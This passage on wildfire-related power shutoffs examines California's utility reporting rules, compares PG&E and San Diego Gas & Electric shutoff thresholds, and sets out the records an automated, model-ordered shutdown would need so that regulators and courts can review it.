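The California Supreme Court wanted to keep liability out of the shutoff decision. But the company already faces liability for fires, so barring claims over shutoffs leaves it liable only when it keeps the power on. One remedy would be to make the company pay customers a fixed amount for each hour without power, regardless of fault. This would bring its threshold for shutting off power closer to the right one without asking a jury to judge the shutoff. If the payment were too high, though, the company might leave a dangerous line on to save money.

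Managers can also face pressure to keep the power on. Those at a utility that has never had a disastrous fire may worry more about complaints over shutdowns than about a possible lawsuit.

A forecast trip would make either bias easier to detect, because the company has to write down its threshold. A regulator can compare that number with the costs and losses the company assumed. An officer under the same pressures may cut the power too readily without having a specific threshold in mind.

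### What California requires utilities to report

California's reports after each shutoff are a good starting point for an accountable system, even though they cover human decisions. The table shows what the main parts of these reports can and can't establish.

| Part of the record | What outsiders can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Whether the utility followed its own rule | Whether the rule is a good one |
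| A named decider | Whom to question about the decision | How much the models shaped it |
| Forecast and measured weather | Whether the expected wind arrived | Whether it would have caused a fire |
| Inspection findings | Whether the wind damaged the lines | Whether wires touched without leaving a trace |
| Complaints | What harm customers reported | What happened to people who never complained |

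Utilities must also report before each fire season. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026) sets out the requirements. The company must identify the circuits most likely to lose power, state how often it shut each one off in the previous four years and describe what it is doing to reduce the risk. It must also list recommendations from local governments, disability groups and others on what its support centres should provide, and explain why it accepted or rejected each one.

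PG&E must record each type of complaint customers make about these centres, how many people made it, and what the company did in response or why it did nothing. This is a practical answer to Davies's accountability sink, because somebody at the company has to read the complaints and reply, but it works only if they take the task seriously. The cover page of the 2026 report calls it the 2024 report, probably because someone reused an old file, which suggests that such reports can become routine.

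### Why the reports are not enough

A comparison of two Californian utilities by Khan and colleagues supports their criticism that shutoff decisions lack transparency and consistency.

| Factor in a shutoff | PG&E | San Diego Gas & Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph | Above 25 mph |
| Forecast gusts | Above 30 mph | Above 35 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% | Below 20% |
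| Moisture in dead twigs | Below 9% | Below 7% |
| Expected flame length | Above 10 feet | Not reported |
| Trees that could fall on a line | Included | Not reported |

The different thresholds may be reasonable, since the two companies differ in climate, vegetation and equipment. But readers can't judge this without knowing how each company weighed the harm of a shutoff against the danger of a fire. They also can't compare how often the companies call off planned shutoffs, because the San Diego reports in the study cover only shutoffs that went ahead.

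The study's attempt to reproduce PG&E's decisions also shows how much the reports leave unexplained. The basic version of its classifier was right in 92.5% of test cases, but a program that always predicted a shutoff would have been right about 89% of the time, because only 11.4% of the records were cancelled shutoffs. The classifier recognised only half of the cancellations, where the company's reasons would be especially useful to know.

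Khan and colleagues had few records to work with, and a larger set might show a clearer pattern. The officers may also have had good reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a late report from a weather station, but outsiders can't check those reasons.

### What a machine-ordered shutdown would have to record

An automatic shutdown needs all the records that California requires for a human decision, plus enough information to reconstruct what the model did and identify who allowed it to act.

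| Additional record | Why investigators would need it |
|---|---|
| Model version, training period and last change | To check that the version that acted was the one somebody had approved |
| Every input as it arrived, including late and missing data | To replay the decision, since later corrections to weather data could change the result |
| The probability, the threshold and the exact time of the trip | To check that the system followed its rule |
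| Who approved the model and the threshold, and the costs and losses they assumed | To identify the people responsible and test their reasoning |
| Who could have stopped the shutdown, what they saw and how long they had | To avoid blaming someone who had no real control |
| What the same model did at other sites | To find errors that affected several places at once |
| Forecasts that came close to the threshold without a shutdown | To investigate missed trips as well as false ones |

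The record of decisions not to shut down fills a serious gap in California's reports, which utilities file only after a shutoff or, in some cases, after a warning they later withdrew. A utility that never considered cutting the power would have no such report to file, even if its lines then started a fire. People rarely write down why they did nothing, but software can easily log a model's forecast every hour.

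Such a log could also be damaging evidence in court. If PacifiCorp had been running a model in September 2020 that estimated the chance of a disastrous fire at 8%, with a threshold of 2%, the plaintiffs' lawyers could have shown exactly when the company should have acted. A cautious legal department might advise against running a model in shadow mode or keeping its results for long. The regulator should make the records compulsory, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems, and treat a missing log as a violation in itself.

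Suppliers may object that the model is a trade secret, and utilities may worry that detailed logs would help an attacker. PG&E already files a confidential version of its list of critical facilities. A utility could do the same with model logs, giving the regulator the full record and publishing only the criteria, the threshold and the results. Its contract with the supplier would also have to let investigators run the old version of the model without the supplier's help, because lawsuits over a fire can last for years, as the Oregon case has, and the supplier may have replaced the model or gone out of business by then.
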